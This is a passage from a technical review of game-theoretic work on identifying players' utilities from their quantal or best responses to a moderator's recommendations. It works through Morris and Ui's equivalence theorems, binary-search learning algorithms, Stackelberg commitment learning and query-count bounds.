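- for every pair in which neither strategy dominates the other, the utility-difference vector in one game is a positive multiple of the vector in the other.

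The multiple may vary from pair to pair. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem that a linear inequality implied by several others is a combination of them with non-negative weights. Let w and w′ be the gains from the same switch in the two games. Whenever the switch does no harm in the first game, it does none in the second, so by the lemma there is a number x ≥ 0 such that x·w ≤ w′ in every entry. This x cannot be zero, because then w′ would have no negative entry and one strategy would dominate the other. The same reasoning about the reverse switch gives a positive y such that w′ ≤ y·w in every entry. So x·w ≤ y·w in every entry, and because w has both positive and negative entries, x must equal y. Therefore w′ = x·w.

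Morris and Ui then show that the multiples agree by using the sum of differences, as Alanqary and colleagues do. This gives Morris and Ui's Corollary 3, which states that better-response equivalence is the same as positive affine equivalence in generic games without strictly dominated strategies. The corollary imposes its conditions on both games and Theorem 4 only on the true one, but this makes no difference because any game with the same quantal-response sets also satisfies them.

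Morris and Ui note that this fact had already appeared in a master's thesis that Sela wrote in Hebrew in 1992, a 1993 article by Blume, a footnote in Monderer and Shapley's 1996 article on potential games, and a 2001 article by Maskin and Tirole. They see their new contribution as the treatment of dominated strategies and of the gap between better-response equivalence and the weaker best-response equivalence. Alanqary and colleagues cite none of these works.

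Alanqary and colleagues turn the equivalence into a way of learning utilities. Morris and Ui take a player's comparisons at all beliefs as given and do not address how to observe them. In the moderator's protocol, the recommendation mechanism creates the belief, and the player's compliance or deviation reveals the comparison. The two-entry argument in the lemma is also more practical than Farkas' lemma, because it specifies which beliefs to try and what to look for at each one. Alanqary and colleagues build an algorithm on this argument and count the mechanisms the algorithm needs.

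### When dominance does no harm

Unlike Theorem 4, Morris and Ui's results also show which games with dominated strategies the moderator could still learn. One of their examples shows how dominance can leave the scale of the utilities undetermined. In the table, x and y are positive numbers with y between x/2 and 2x.

| Row player's strategy | Against the first strategy | Against the second or third |
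|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | −2x |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2y | −y |

Strategy 3 always dominates strategy 1, so they never tie. A tie between them would have fixed the relative scale. If p is the probability that the opponent plays their first strategy, strategies 1 and 2 tie at p = 2/3 and strategies 2 and 3 tie at p = 1/3, whatever x and y are. The moderator could conclude only that y/x lies between 1/2 and 2, because strategy 3 would not dominate strategy 1 outside that range.

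Comparisons between mixed strategies would close this gap. Suppose the player is sure that her opponent will not play his first strategy, and she must choose between strategy 3 and a lottery that picks strategy 1 with probability k and strategy 2 otherwise. She prefers the lottery when k is below y/(2x), so the value of k at which she switches reveals y/x. But the moderator in Alanqary and colleagues' paper only recommends and observes single actions, so it never sees such a choice.

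In other games the moderator needs no lotteries. Morris and Ui give an example in which the row player has four strategies, with utility vectors (4, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 0). Strategy 1 strictly dominates strategy 4, but every other pair has a tie.

| Strategies | Utility-difference vector | Tie at p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (−3, 2) | 2/5 |
| 1 and 3 | (−2, 1) | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, −1) | 1/2 |
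| 2 and 4 | (2, −3) | 3/5 |
| 3 and 4 | (1, −2) | 2/3 |
| 1 and 4 | (−1, −1) | none |

The three ties among strategies 1, 2 and 3 put their differences on one scale, and the three ties among strategies 2, 3 and 4 do the same for theirs. Both groups contain the pair 2 and 3, so they share a scale. The moderator can then calculate the missing vector as w(1, 4) = w(1, 2) + w(2, 4) = (−3, 2) + (2, −3) = (−1, −1). It learns how much better strategy 1 is than strategy 4, even though the player's choice between them never varies.

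Proposition 2 gives the general condition that any two strategies must be connected by a sequence in which no strategy dominates another one or two places away. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 meets this condition here. When every player's strategies meet it in a generic game, better-response equivalence again reduces to positive affine equivalence, and quantal-response sets are enough to identify the utilities.

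Strategies 1, 2 and 3 of this example also disprove Alanqary and colleagues' remark that their dominance condition ensures every action is a best response to some recommendation. None of the three dominates another, yet strategy 3 is never the best choice, because strategy 1 is better when p is above 1/3 and strategy 2 is better when p is below 1/2. Playing strategy 1 with probability 0.4 and strategy 2 with probability 0.6 gives an expected utility of 2.2 whatever the opponent does, while strategy 3 gives only 2. Theorem 4 is unaffected, because its proof compares actions in pairs and does not require any of them to be best. A moderator who recommends strategy 3 can see when the player might switch to strategy 1 and when to strategy 2, and can locate both ties, but a player who always chose a best response would never play strategy 3.

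## Why best responses reveal less

Suppose the player's utilities from *c* in the three-action example are (−3, 6) instead of (0, 4), while *a* = (4, 0) and *b* = (3, 2) stay the same. The utility-difference vector w(*b*, *c*) doubles from (−3, 2) to (−6, 4), so *b* and *c* still tie when the player believes L has probability p = 2/5. Actions *a* and *b* still tie at p = 2/3. In both versions, a player who always best-responds plays *c* below 2/5, *b* between 2/5 and 2/3, and *a* above 2/3.

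The two versions are not positive affine equivalent, because w(*b*, *c*) has doubled and w(*a*, *b*) has not. What moves is the tie between *a* and *c*. Their difference is now (−7, 6), so they tie when 7p = 6(1 − p), at p = 6/13 instead of 1/2. A best responder never shows where this tie lies, because she plays *b* at both of these beliefs. Quantal-response sets do show it. At p = 0.48, which is between 6/13 and 1/2, the two versions look like this:

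| | Worth of *a* | Worth of *b* | Worth of *c* | Set if she hears *a* | Set if she hears *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *c* = (0, 4) | 1.92 | 2.48 | 2.08 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*b*, *c*} |
| Modified, *c* = (−3, 6) | 1.92 | 2.48 | 1.68 | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

If the moderator recommends *a* at this belief and sees the player switch to *c* even once, it can rule out the modified version.

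The extra information comes from seeing actions that are better than the recommended one without being best. Noise alone does not provide it. Suppose a player follows any advice half the time and best-responds the other half. At p = 0.48, she plays *a* or *b* after hearing *a*, and *b* or *c* after hearing *c*, in both versions, so her choices there do not distinguish them. Now suppose a player has no randomness and always switches to the action that improves least on the advice. When she hears *a*, she plays *c* in the original version and *b* in the modified one, so a single choice tells them apart.

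An improvement-only player plays such actions less often as her rationality parameter β grows. If the moderator always recommends *a* at p = 0.48 in the original version, she plays *c* about 30 per cent of the time at β = 1, but only about once in 3,000 choices at β = 20. Her quantal-response set is the same in both cases. Alanqary and colleagues note that her behaviour converges to best response as β goes to infinity, and that the moderator can then no longer learn her utilities.

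The missing information matters when the list of actions changes. Suppose the actions are routes and route *b* closes. A player with belief 0.48 then takes *c* in the original version and *a* in the modified one. A moderator who had watched her best responses at every belief while *b* was open could not predict which route she would take.

### What the borders between best responses determine

Morris and Ui call two games best-response equivalent if every player has the same best responses at every belief in both. Their Proposition 4 shows exactly how much freedom this leaves. Two generic games are best-response equivalent if and only if

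- the same pairs of actions tie for best at some belief in both games, and
- for each of these pairs, the utility-difference vector in one game is a positive multiple of the vector in the other.

The multiple may vary from pair to pair, and the proposition does not directly cover pairs that never tie for best. The generic condition ensures that if the best-response regions of two actions touch, they share a proper border, not just a corner.

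Morris and Ui prove this with Farkas' lemma, as they did for better-response equivalence, but the idea is quicker to see geometrically. On the border between two actions' regions, the player is indifferent between those actions, so any game with the same best responses must make her indifferent there too. The border is part of a flat surface, and even a small part determines the whole surface, which in turn determines the proportions of the utility-difference vector. In the example, *a* and *c* share no border because *b*'s region lies between theirs.

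We can therefore multiply w(*a*, *b*) by any positive number x and w(*b*, *c*) by any positive number y without changing a best response. Actions *a* and *c* then tie at

p = (2x + 2y) / (3x + 5y),

which gives 1/2 when x = y and 6/13 when y = 2x. By choosing the ratio of y to x we can put this tie anywhere between 2/5 and 2/3. Best responses show that it lies somewhere in *b*'s region and nothing more.

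Liu's two games, described earlier, share their best responses for the same reason, because the region of Bottom separates those of Top and Middle.

The same thing can happen when the opponent has more than two actions. Morris and Ui illustrate it with a family of symmetric two-player games, g(x, y), where x and y are any positive numbers. Each player's utilities are:

| Own strategy | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
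|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | −x | −2x |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2y | −y | y |

Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities the player assigns to the opponent's three strategies. She prefers strategy 1 to strategy 2 when π₁ ≥ π₂ + 2π₃, and strategy 3 to strategy 2 when π₃ ≥ π₂ + 2π₁. The two conditions cannot hold at once, since adding them would give 0 ≥ π₁ + 2π₂ + π₃. So strategy 1 is best where the first condition holds, strategy 3 where the second holds, and strategy 2 everywhere else. Neither condition contains x or y, so all the games in the family are best-response equivalent.

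Quantal-response sets would distinguish them. At the belief (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), strategy 2 is best, strategy 1 is worth −0.6x and strategy 3 −0.9y. A player who hears strategy 3 might switch to strategy 1 if x = y = 1, but never if x = 2 and y = 1. Morris and Ui show that a game in the family is better-response equivalent to g(1, 1) only if x = y.

Letting the player choose lotteries over her actions would not help here, although it did help with dominated actions under quantal responses. A best responder is willing to play a lottery only if every action in it is a best response. Morris and Ui conclude that two games with the same best responses among single actions also have the same best responses among lotteries.

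### When best responses are enough

A player with two actions, neither weakly dominated, has only one utility-difference vector. Her two actions must tie at some belief, where both are best responses, so her best responses determine her utilities up to positive affine equivalence. They reveal as much about her utilities as quantal-response sets do.

With three or more actions, what best responses reveal about utilities depends on which best-response regions touch. Suppose each action is best at some belief, and the region of one action, *b*, separates the others into two groups whose regions never touch. Then we can multiply all the utility differences between *b* and one of the groups by any positive factor without changing any best response. The modified example doubles the utility differences between *b* and *c*.

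This never changes a best response. At a belief where *b* is best, every other action is no better than *b*, and stretching a loss leaves it a loss. At a belief where an action from one group is best, stretching keeps it ahead of *b* and the rest of its group. Only an action *d* from the other group could overtake it, and only if *d* were better than *b* at that belief. But *d* is also strictly better than *b* at any belief inside the region where *d* is best. Since expected utility is linear in beliefs, *d* would be better than *b* everywhere on the straight line between the two beliefs. So *b* would not be best anywhere on that line, and the regions of the two groups would have to meet along it, which contradicts the assumption.

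If the opponent has only two actions, the beliefs form a line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the best-response regions are consecutive intervals. Every interval except the first and the last separates the intervals on either side of it. Best responses therefore cannot identify the utilities of a generic player who faces such an opponent and has three or more undominated actions, each best at some belief. With k such actions, there are k − 1 borders, each with its own unknown factor. One factor can serve as the overall scale, which leaves k − 2 ratios unknown. For a player with ten such actions, quantal-response sets would reveal eight ratios that best responses do not.

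An action that is never best is even harder to learn about. In the last section's example, the utility vectors were (4, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). No action dominates another, but (2, 2) is never the best choice, so lowering it to (1.9, 1.9) would change no best response. The observer can only put upper limits on the utility of such an action.

Best responses can reveal more when the opponent has more actions, but they don't always. Suppose the player earns 1 for correctly guessing which of three actions the opponent will take and 0 otherwise, so her utility vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The three best-response regions meet where she thinks all three actions are equally likely, and each region borders the other two. Best responses then determine all three utility-difference vectors up to scale, and the scale is the same for all three because two of the differences must add up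 to the third. Morris and Ui prove in Corollary 6 that this happens in any generic game where every pair of a player's actions ties for best at some belief. The games g(x, y) have the same numbers of actions as the guessing game, but the region of strategy 2 separates the other two regions, so strategies 1 and 3 never tie for best.

Morris and Ui's Proposition 5, which adapts their sequence condition for better responses, shows that not every pair of actions has to tie. It is enough that any two actions are linked by a sequence in which each action ties for best with the next one and with the one after that.

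Many economic choices fail this test. Suppose a player decides how much to invest, and each further step up gains her less than the last, whatever the others do. At any belief, her expected utility rises to a peak and then falls as she invests more. Morris and Ui call such utilities own-strategy unimodal. In a generic game without dominated strategies, the best-response regions line up in the order of the actions, however many actions the opponent has. Their Proposition 7 shows that the games with the same best responses are exactly those in which the gain from each step up is multiplied by its own positive factor. An observer of best responses therefore cannot tell whether returns diminish, since suitable factors can make later gains larger than earlier ones.

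### The front of the utility polytope

Alanqary and colleagues also proved that utilities cannot be learned from best responses in some generic games without weakly dominated actions (their Theorem 5). The proof gives two games in which a player has four actions and her opponent has two. Her best responses are the same in both games, but her utilities are not. No positive affine change turns one game into the other, because two of her utility vectors are (0, 8) and (8, 0) in both games, and any positive affine change that preserves those two would leave her other utilities unchanged too. The modified example above has only three actions, the fewest for which best responses can leave utilities undetermined when no action is weakly dominated.

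Theorem 6 describes all the games that an observer cannot tell apart by seeing only best responses. It uses the utility polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all of a player's utility vectors. (A polytope is a shape with corners and flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube.) In the original example, the utility polytope is the triangle with corners *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4), with utility against L on the horizontal axis and utility against R on the vertical axis.

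A belief p corresponds to the direction (p, 1 − p), which points up and to the right. If a ruler slides across the triangle in that direction, held perpendicular to it, all points along the ruler have the same expected utility, which rises as the ruler moves. The last corner the ruler touches is the best response. If it leaves the triangle along a whole edge, the actions at both ends of that edge are best responses.

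The normal cone of a corner is the set of directions in which the ruler touches that corner last. The normal cone of an edge is the set of directions in which the ruler touches the whole edge last. Together, these cones make up the normal fan, which divides all directions into sectors. Beliefs cover only the directions in which neither coordinate is negative. In the example, the sector boundaries within that range lie in the directions (2, 3) and (2, 1), which correspond to the beliefs 2/5 and 2/3.

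Two generic games have the same best responses if and only if each player's normal fans agree over these nonnegative directions, with the same action attached to each slice. In the triangle, best responses don't reveal the tie between *a* and *c* because the edge joining them faces down and to the left, and no belief corresponds to that direction. Moving *c* to (−3, 6) doubles the length of the edge from *b* to *c* without tilting it. The edge from *a* to *c* does tilt, but this doesn't change the best responses because they depend only on the nonnegative directions.

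To get rid of the back altogether, Alanqary and colleagues fill in everything below and to the left of the polytope. In the original example, the resulting shape consists of all points (L, R) that satisfy four inequalities:

- R ≤ 4
- 2L + 3R ≤ 12
- 2L + R ≤ 8
- L ≤ 4

By Theorem 6, the indistinguishable games are those whose utility vectors are the corners of a shape with the same normal fan as this one. We can find them by sliding the four sides in or out without tilting them, as long as no side disappears. The positions of the sides give four free numbers. Positive affine changes account for three of these, with one scale overall and one added constant for each of the opponent's two actions. The fourth is the ratio that we cannot learn from best responses. The modified example moves the top side from R = 4 to R = 6 and leaves the other three unchanged.

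When the opponent has three actions, the front of the polytope can contain flat faces as well as edges. If the edges of a triangular face keep their directions, their lengths must all grow or shrink by the same factor. This happens in the guessing game, where the whole polytope is one triangle facing forwards. In g(x, y), only two edges of the triangle face forwards, and each can change length independently.

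Theorem 6 needs one more assumption than Alanqary and colleagues state. Its proof assumes that every undominated action is a corner of the filled-in shape. But an action that is never best, such as the one worth (2, 2), lies inside the shape, so a description based on corners leaves it out. The theorem holds if each action is the only best response at some belief.

### What best responses are still good for

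An observer who wants to know only how a player will respond does not need the missing ratios. Morris and Ui point out that best-response equivalent games have the same correlated equilibria, so a moderator can find recommendations that players will follow without identifying their utilities. Best responses are also enough for a leader who wants to choose the best public commitment. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, studied how such a leader can learn about a follower whose utilities she does not know. They give a small game to show what commitment is worth (the leader's utility comes first):

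| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays U, which is better for her whatever the follower does. His best response is L, so she gets 2. If she commits to D first, he plays R and she gets 3. She does even better by committing to play U and D with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing R, she gets 3.5 on average. She only needs to know one thing about his utilities, which is that he switches from L to R when the probability of D reaches one half.

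The same holds in larger games. Once the leader knows the region of commitments in which each follower action is best, she can find the best commitment in each region by linear programming and compare the results. She does not need to know how the follower ranks the actions he does not choose.

Letchford and colleagues first try random commitments until they have a point in each sufficiently large region. They then find points on the borders by binary search, which repeatedly halves the line between two commitments that produce different responses. A third region can interfere with this search by lying between the two, as *b* lies between *a* and *c* in the example. The leader then has to search along another line if the two regions share a border elsewhere, but she can ignore the tie between their responses if they share none.

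Suppose the leader has m actions, the follower has n, and L is now the number of bits of precision. With high probability, the method finds all the borders with

O(F·n log n + m·n²·L)

queries, where F is one divided by the share of all commitments that the smallest region considered takes up. The second term grows in proportion to the number of bits, and therefore with the logarithm of the precision. Best responses are thus no slower than quantal-response sets at locating a tie they can reveal.

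The first term can be far larger. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that the smallest region may shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows, so random commitments may take exponentially long to hit it even if the leader has only two actions. Their method instead keeps an outer estimate of each region and tests its corners, where an undiscovered region could still be hiding. It needs

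O(m·n²·L + n·C(m + n, m))

queries, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. This is polynomial if either player's number of actions is fixed, but exponential if both grow together.

Peng and colleagues also proved that some games require exponentially many queries whatever method the leader uses. In their construction, one follower action may be best only when the leader spreads her probability almost evenly over a particular half of her actions. She does not know which half, or whether such a half exists. With 20 actions there are 184,756 possible halves, and each query can test only one. The moderator of an improvement-only player could avoid this search by comparing the hidden action with a recommended one at beliefs where neither is best.

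The lower bound of Peng and colleagues also covers approximately optimal commitments, so a more optimistic statement in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) cannot be true of every game without further assumptions. According to that paper, earlier methods find a nearly optimal commitment with a number of queries polynomial in both players' numbers of actions and logarithmic in the allowed error.

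Some games have enough structure to make the search easy. In a security game, a defender spreads guards over n targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The attacker's utility from a target depends only on how well that target is guarded. The defender can therefore leave unguarded every target the attacker has not yet chosen and see whether the attacker now prefers one of them. Peng and colleagues' method needs O(n³·L) queries for these games, compared with roughly n^6.5·L for an earlier method by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia.

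For general games, *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) identifies gaps in the method of Peng and colleagues. That method assumes that an indifferent follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Even when all its assumptions hold, it can fail because a binary search may run along a line that lies entirely within one region. It can also need exponentially many queries if the randomly chosen commitments have too many digits. Bacchiocchi and colleagues test a point just inside each corner instead of the corner itself, so that ties no longer matter, and they limit the number of digits. Their algorithm finds an optimal commitment with probability at least 1 − ζ, using about n²·(m⁷·L·log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)) queries, up to logarithmic factors.

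## The learning algorithm and its logarithmic query count

Theorem 4 assumes that the moderator has seen a player's quantal-response sets at every belief, which would take infinitely many mechanisms. Alanqary and colleagues also give an algorithm that follows the steps of their proof and recovers approximate utilities from finitely many mechanisms. The moderator finds the sign of every entry in each utility-difference vector, then finds the ratios between the entries by binary search, and finally solves linear equations to put all the vectors on one scale.

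### Finding the signs

In Algorithm 1, the moderator tests whether a player gains or loses by switching actions against a particular combination of the others' actions. It always recommends that combination to the others, so the player is certain it will occur, and it recommends each of her own actions to her equally often. If she ever switches from *a* to *b*, then *b* is at least as good as *a* against that combination.

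In the three-action example, where *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4), two mechanisms are enough to find the signs for all pairs of actions. When the opponent always hears L, the player never switches from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c* or from *a* to *c*, so all three switches lose against L. When he always hears R, she makes each of these switches some of the time, so all three gain against R. In general, the moderator needs d mechanisms per player, where d is the number of combinations of the others' actions, and the same d mechanisms cover all pairs of her actions.

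Algorithm 1 records a utility difference of exactly zero as positive, which would cause a problem if the moderator later divided by that difference. Alanqary and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every utility difference has an absolute value of at least some c₀ > 0. Without that assumption, the moderator could still detect a zero in the same way as any other tie.

### Finding the ratios by binary search

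Suppose the moderator wants the proportions of w(*b*, *c*), which is really (−3, 2). It always recommends *b* to the player, and it recommends R and L to the opponent in the proportion 1 to τ. Her belief in L is then τ/(1 + τ), and her expected gain from switching to *c* is

(2 − 3τ)/(1 + τ).

So *c* is in her quantal-response set as long as τ is at most 2/3. This root is the gain against R divided by the loss against L.

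Algorithm 2 finds the root by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to C, where C is an upper limit on the size of any utility difference. In the example, C is 4 because w(*a*, *c*) = (−4, 4). If *c* is in the set at the midpoint, the root lies in the upper half, otherwise in the lower half.

| τ tried | Belief in L | Expected gain from *c* | Is *c* in the set? | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
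| 2 | 2/3 | −4/3 | no | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | no | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3/7 | −1/7 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |

The moderator learns only the yes or no in the fourth column. After k steps the interval has width 4/2^k, which falls below 0.01 after nine steps and below 0.0001 after sixteen, so a hundredfold gain in precision takes seven more mechanisms. After nine steps the root lies between 0.6641 and 0.6719. If the moderator takes the midpoint and sets the R entry to 1, its estimate of the L entry is −1/0.668, or −1.497, compared with the true value of −1.5.

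With more than two combinations of the others' actions, Algorithm 3 runs several such searches and combines their results. For example, if the utility-difference vector is (3, 1, −2), the moderator sets the first entry to 1 and compares it with the third. The root is 3/2, so the third entry is −2/3. The moderator cannot compare the first entry with the second because both are positive, so it compares the second with the third. That root is 1/2, so the second entry is half of 2/3, or 1/3. The result, (1, 1/3, −2/3), is proportional to the original vector. A vector with d entries takes d − 1 searches.

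The interval that Algorithm 2 prescribes can be too short to contain the root. A root is one utility difference divided by another, so it can be as large as C/c₀, which exceeds C whenever c₀ is below 1. Whether a root falls outside the interval depends on the units of utility. Dividing all the utilities in the example by 8 leaves the quantal-response sets and the three roots (2, 2/3 and 1) unchanged, but it reduces C from 4 to 0.5, so all three roots lie outside the interval. The action would then be in the set at every step, every search would end near 0.5, and the moderator would conclude that all three utility-difference vectors are proportional to (−2, 1).

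Searching from 0 to C/c₀ fixes this. A moderator that knows neither C nor c₀ can try τ = 1, 2, 4 and so on until the action leaves the set, then start halving the interval. Either method adds at most about log₂(C/c₀) steps to a search, so the number of queries still grows logarithmically.

### Finding the common scale

The three searches in the example would give exactly these vectors if the moderator could continue them forever:

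- (−1/2, 1) for *a* and *b*
- (−3/2, 1) for *b* and *c*
- (−1, 1) for *a* and *c*

Each vector still has its own unknown scale. Once all three are on the same scale, the first two must add up to the third, as in the proof of Theorem 4. This gives one equation per column. For scales x, y and z, the solution is x : y : z = 1 : 1 : 2, and setting x to 2 recovers the true utility differences.

After nine steps, the estimated ratio of y to x is 0.992 instead of 1. With only two combinations of the others' actions, there are two equations for three scales, so an exact solution exists even when the estimates are slightly wrong. With more combinations, there are more equations than scales, and small errors make the equations inconsistent. Alanqary and colleagues therefore suggest least squares or similar methods. The moderator also has to fix one scale in advance, because setting every scale to zero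 would also solve the equations.

The error bound in Theorem 7 covers each vector separately but not this last step, which can magnify errors when three utility vectors nearly lie on one line. If *b* is (3, 1.1), as in an earlier variant of the example, an error in the search for *a* and *c* distorts the ratio of y to x ten times as much as in the original game, and the moderator needs about four more halvings to compensate. As the three vectors approach a line, the number of extra halvings grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the distortion.

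### Counting the mechanisms

Let m be the largest number of actions that any player has, n the number of players and M the number of action profiles. A player with m actions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of actions, and each pair takes d − 1 binary searches. Since m times d is M, this is fewer than M(m − 1)/2 searches per player and fewer than nmM/2 in total. Each search takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the desired precision. The sign stage adds only d mechanisms per player. Theorem 7 therefore gives a query count of

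O(n·m·M·log(1/ε)).

For the player in the example, the sign stage takes 2 mechanisms and the three nine-step searches take 27, for a total of 29. If each search has sixteen steps instead, the total is 50.

The query count is logarithmic only in the precision. If n players have m actions each, M is m^n, so the query count grows exponentially with the number of players. The following table assumes that every driver chooses among three roads and that every search takes nine steps.

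| Drivers | Action profiles, M | Binary searches | Mechanisms, including the sign stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 114 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,200 | 11,205 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 590,460 | about 5.5 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 70 billion | about 650 billion |

This growth occurs because an arbitrary game has a separate unknown utility for every player in every profile. Real traffic is usually simpler. If a driver's delay depends only on which road she takes and how many of the nine other drivers take it, 30 numbers describe her utilities instead of 59,049. Theorem 7 does not use such structure, so it is a poor guide to how many mechanisms a large routing platform would need.

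The factor m, by contrast, comes from the algorithm. Alanqary and colleagues search every pair of actions, but the moderator could list a player's actions in any order and search only pairs one or two places apart. These pairs are enough to fix the common scale, as with the sequences of Morris and Ui. A player with ten actions would need 17 pairs instead of 45, and the total would fall to O(n·M·log(1/ε)). But errors in the scales would accumulate along the list.

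The smallest and largest utility differences affect the constants. The moderator calculates a negative entry as −1/τ, so when the root is small, a small error in τ causes a large error in the entry. If the estimated root is 0.11 and the true one 0.10, the estimated entry is −9.1 and the true one −10. The root can be as small as c₀/C, where an error in the root grows by a factor of about (C/c₀)² in the entry. When the moderator uses that entry to calculate further positive ones, the factor can reach about (C/c₀)³. Allowing for this and for the longer starting interval, a search needs roughly

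log₂(1/ε) + 4·log₂(C/c₀)

steps. A game whose largest difference is a thousand times its smallest one therefore needs about 40 extra steps per search.

### Counting the choices

The moderator infers each yes-or-no answer in the binary search from repeated play. A single switch means the answer is yes, but the moderator has to decide how long to wait before concluding that the player will never switch and the answer is no.

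Lemma 3 gives a waiting time. An action in the set has an incentive of at least zero, so its weight under the improvement-only rule is at least exp(0) = 1. The set contains at most m actions, each with a weight of at most exp(βC). The player therefore chooses any given action in the set with a probability of at least 1/(m·exp(βC)), and the chance that it stays unseen for T choices is at most

exp(−T/(m·exp(βC))).

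This is at most δ once T reaches m·exp(βC)·ln(1/δ). With three actions and δ = 0.01, the moderator should wait for about 102 choices if βC is 2 and about 304,000 if βC is 10.

The exponential factor comes entirely from the possibility of a third, much better action. A player with only two actions takes any harmless alternative at least half the time, so seven choices are enough for δ = 0.01 whatever β is. In the example, the same is true near the tie between *b* and *c*, because *a* is then worse than *b* and an improvement-only player who hears *b* never plays it. But near the tie between *a* and *c*, action *b* is better than both by 0.5. A player who hears *a* then chooses *c* with probability

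1/(2 + exp(β/2)).

At β = 1 this is 27 per cent, and 15 choices are enough. At β = 20 it is about one in 22,000, and the moderator needs about 101,000 choices. A perfect best responder never reveals this tie.

The waiting time does not grow as the search approaches a root. An action that lowers the player's utility by 0.001 has probability zero, while one that raises it by 0.001 has a substantial probability, so the moderator can tell them apart as easily as actions far from the tie. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes the same effect in classification, where a sharper jump in the probabilities makes the boundary between two classes easier to locate.

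Without such a jump, the sample count can grow much faster than the query count. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, studied an observer who pays a player to take a particular action and searches for the smallest payment that makes her prefer it. Their only assumption about how she chooses is that over N rounds her total shortfall from the best fixed action grows no faster than the square root of N. Such a player can take a slightly inferior action for a long time, so testing a payment close to the threshold takes many rounds, and halving the distance to the threshold quadruples that number. For a single player with m actions, their search needs a number of tests proportional to m·log(1/ε) but a number of rounds proportional to m/ε².

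For the improvement-only player, the total sample count stays close to logarithmic. Suppose the moderator makes K tests and wants all of them to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. By the union bound, the chance that at least one test fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so it is enough to allow each test an error of δ/K. The total number of choices is then

O(n·m²·M·exp(βC)·log(1/ε)·log(K/δ)).

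Since K grows with log(1/ε), the last factor grows only with log log(1/ε). Alanqary and colleagues describe the "sample complexity" as logarithmic in their abstract, although Theorem 7 bounds the number of mechanisms, not choices. The number of choices is also nearly logarithmic in 1/ε, as long as β, C and the game stay fixed.

In the example with β = 1 and an overall error of 1 per cent, these waiting times total about 45,000 choices for nine-step searches and about 77,000 for sixteen-step searches. If the number of choices grew with 1/ε² instead, the same hundredfold gain in precision would require ten thousand times as many. Raising β to 2.5 increases the total far more than the extra precision does, to about 18 million choices for nine-step searches.

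The small extra factor arises because the moderator repeats each test until it is almost certain of the answer. According to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023), Karp and Kleinberg showed in 2007 that a noisy binary search can avoid this factor. In their model, the probability of a given answer only rises or only falls along the interval. This need not be true here, because a player who hears *c* may switch to *b* more often, not less, as a third action becomes less attractive.

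The query count alone can make a method seem to need less data than it does. Each row of a mechanism sets the player's belief after one recommendation, so a single mechanism can include a separate test for each of her actions. Combining tests could divide the query count by up to m. But she would hear each recommendation only a fraction of the time, so the moderator would have to observe just as many choices as before.

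### Stopping without knowing the rationality parameter

The waiting time in Lemma 3 depends on β, which the moderator is assumed not to know. An upper limit on βC would be enough, but a limit that is too low can lead to serious errors. Suppose the moderator plans for βC = 2 and waits for 102 choices, while the true value is 10. If a third action is better than the advice by the full amount C, an action exactly as good as the advice appears about once in 22,000 choices. The moderator would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time and discard the wrong half of the interval.

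No fixed waiting time works for every β, but under the improvement-only rule the moderator can use the player's choices to decide when to stop. The recommended action always has weight 1, and every other action in the set has at least that weight, so the player is at least as likely to take any given action in the set as to follow the advice. The moderator can keep repeating the recommendation until the player has followed it seven times. If the action under test belongs to the set, the chance that she follows the advice seven times before taking that action once is at most (1/2)⁷, which is below 1 per cent.

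This stopping rule doesn't require knowing β or C, but it doesn't save time. In the example with β = 20, a player near the tie between *a* and *c* who is advised to play *a* would need about 154,000 choices on average to follow the advice seven times. Like Lemma 3, the rule relies on the player never taking an action worse than the advice, because a single mistaken choice would count as proof that the action belongs to the set.

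### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

A simple counting argument shows that no method can avoid the factor log(1/ε). The argument comes from *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies an observer that learns utilities by offering payments. The lower bound holds however the players behave, because it uses only what the observer can see.

In the example of two drivers who each choose among three roads, the moderator can learn at most ten numbers about their utilities, as an earlier section showed. If each number could take 100 values, there would be 100¹⁰ possible games to distinguish. Each round shows the moderator one of nine action profiles, so T rounds can produce at most 9^T different records. The moderator cannot identify the game unless there are at least as many possible records as games, which requires at least 21 rounds.

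For the general bound, Zhang and colleagues set every player's utility from her first action to zero and let all her other utilities take values spaced 2ε apart between 0 and 1. This leaves at least nM/2 free numbers, each with about 1/(2ε) possible values. An estimate with an error below ε identifies each value exactly, so the observer needs about (nM/2)·log₂(1/ε) bits of information. A single action profile carries at most log₂ M bits. The number of rounds must therefore be at least of the order of

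n·M·log(1/ε) / log M.

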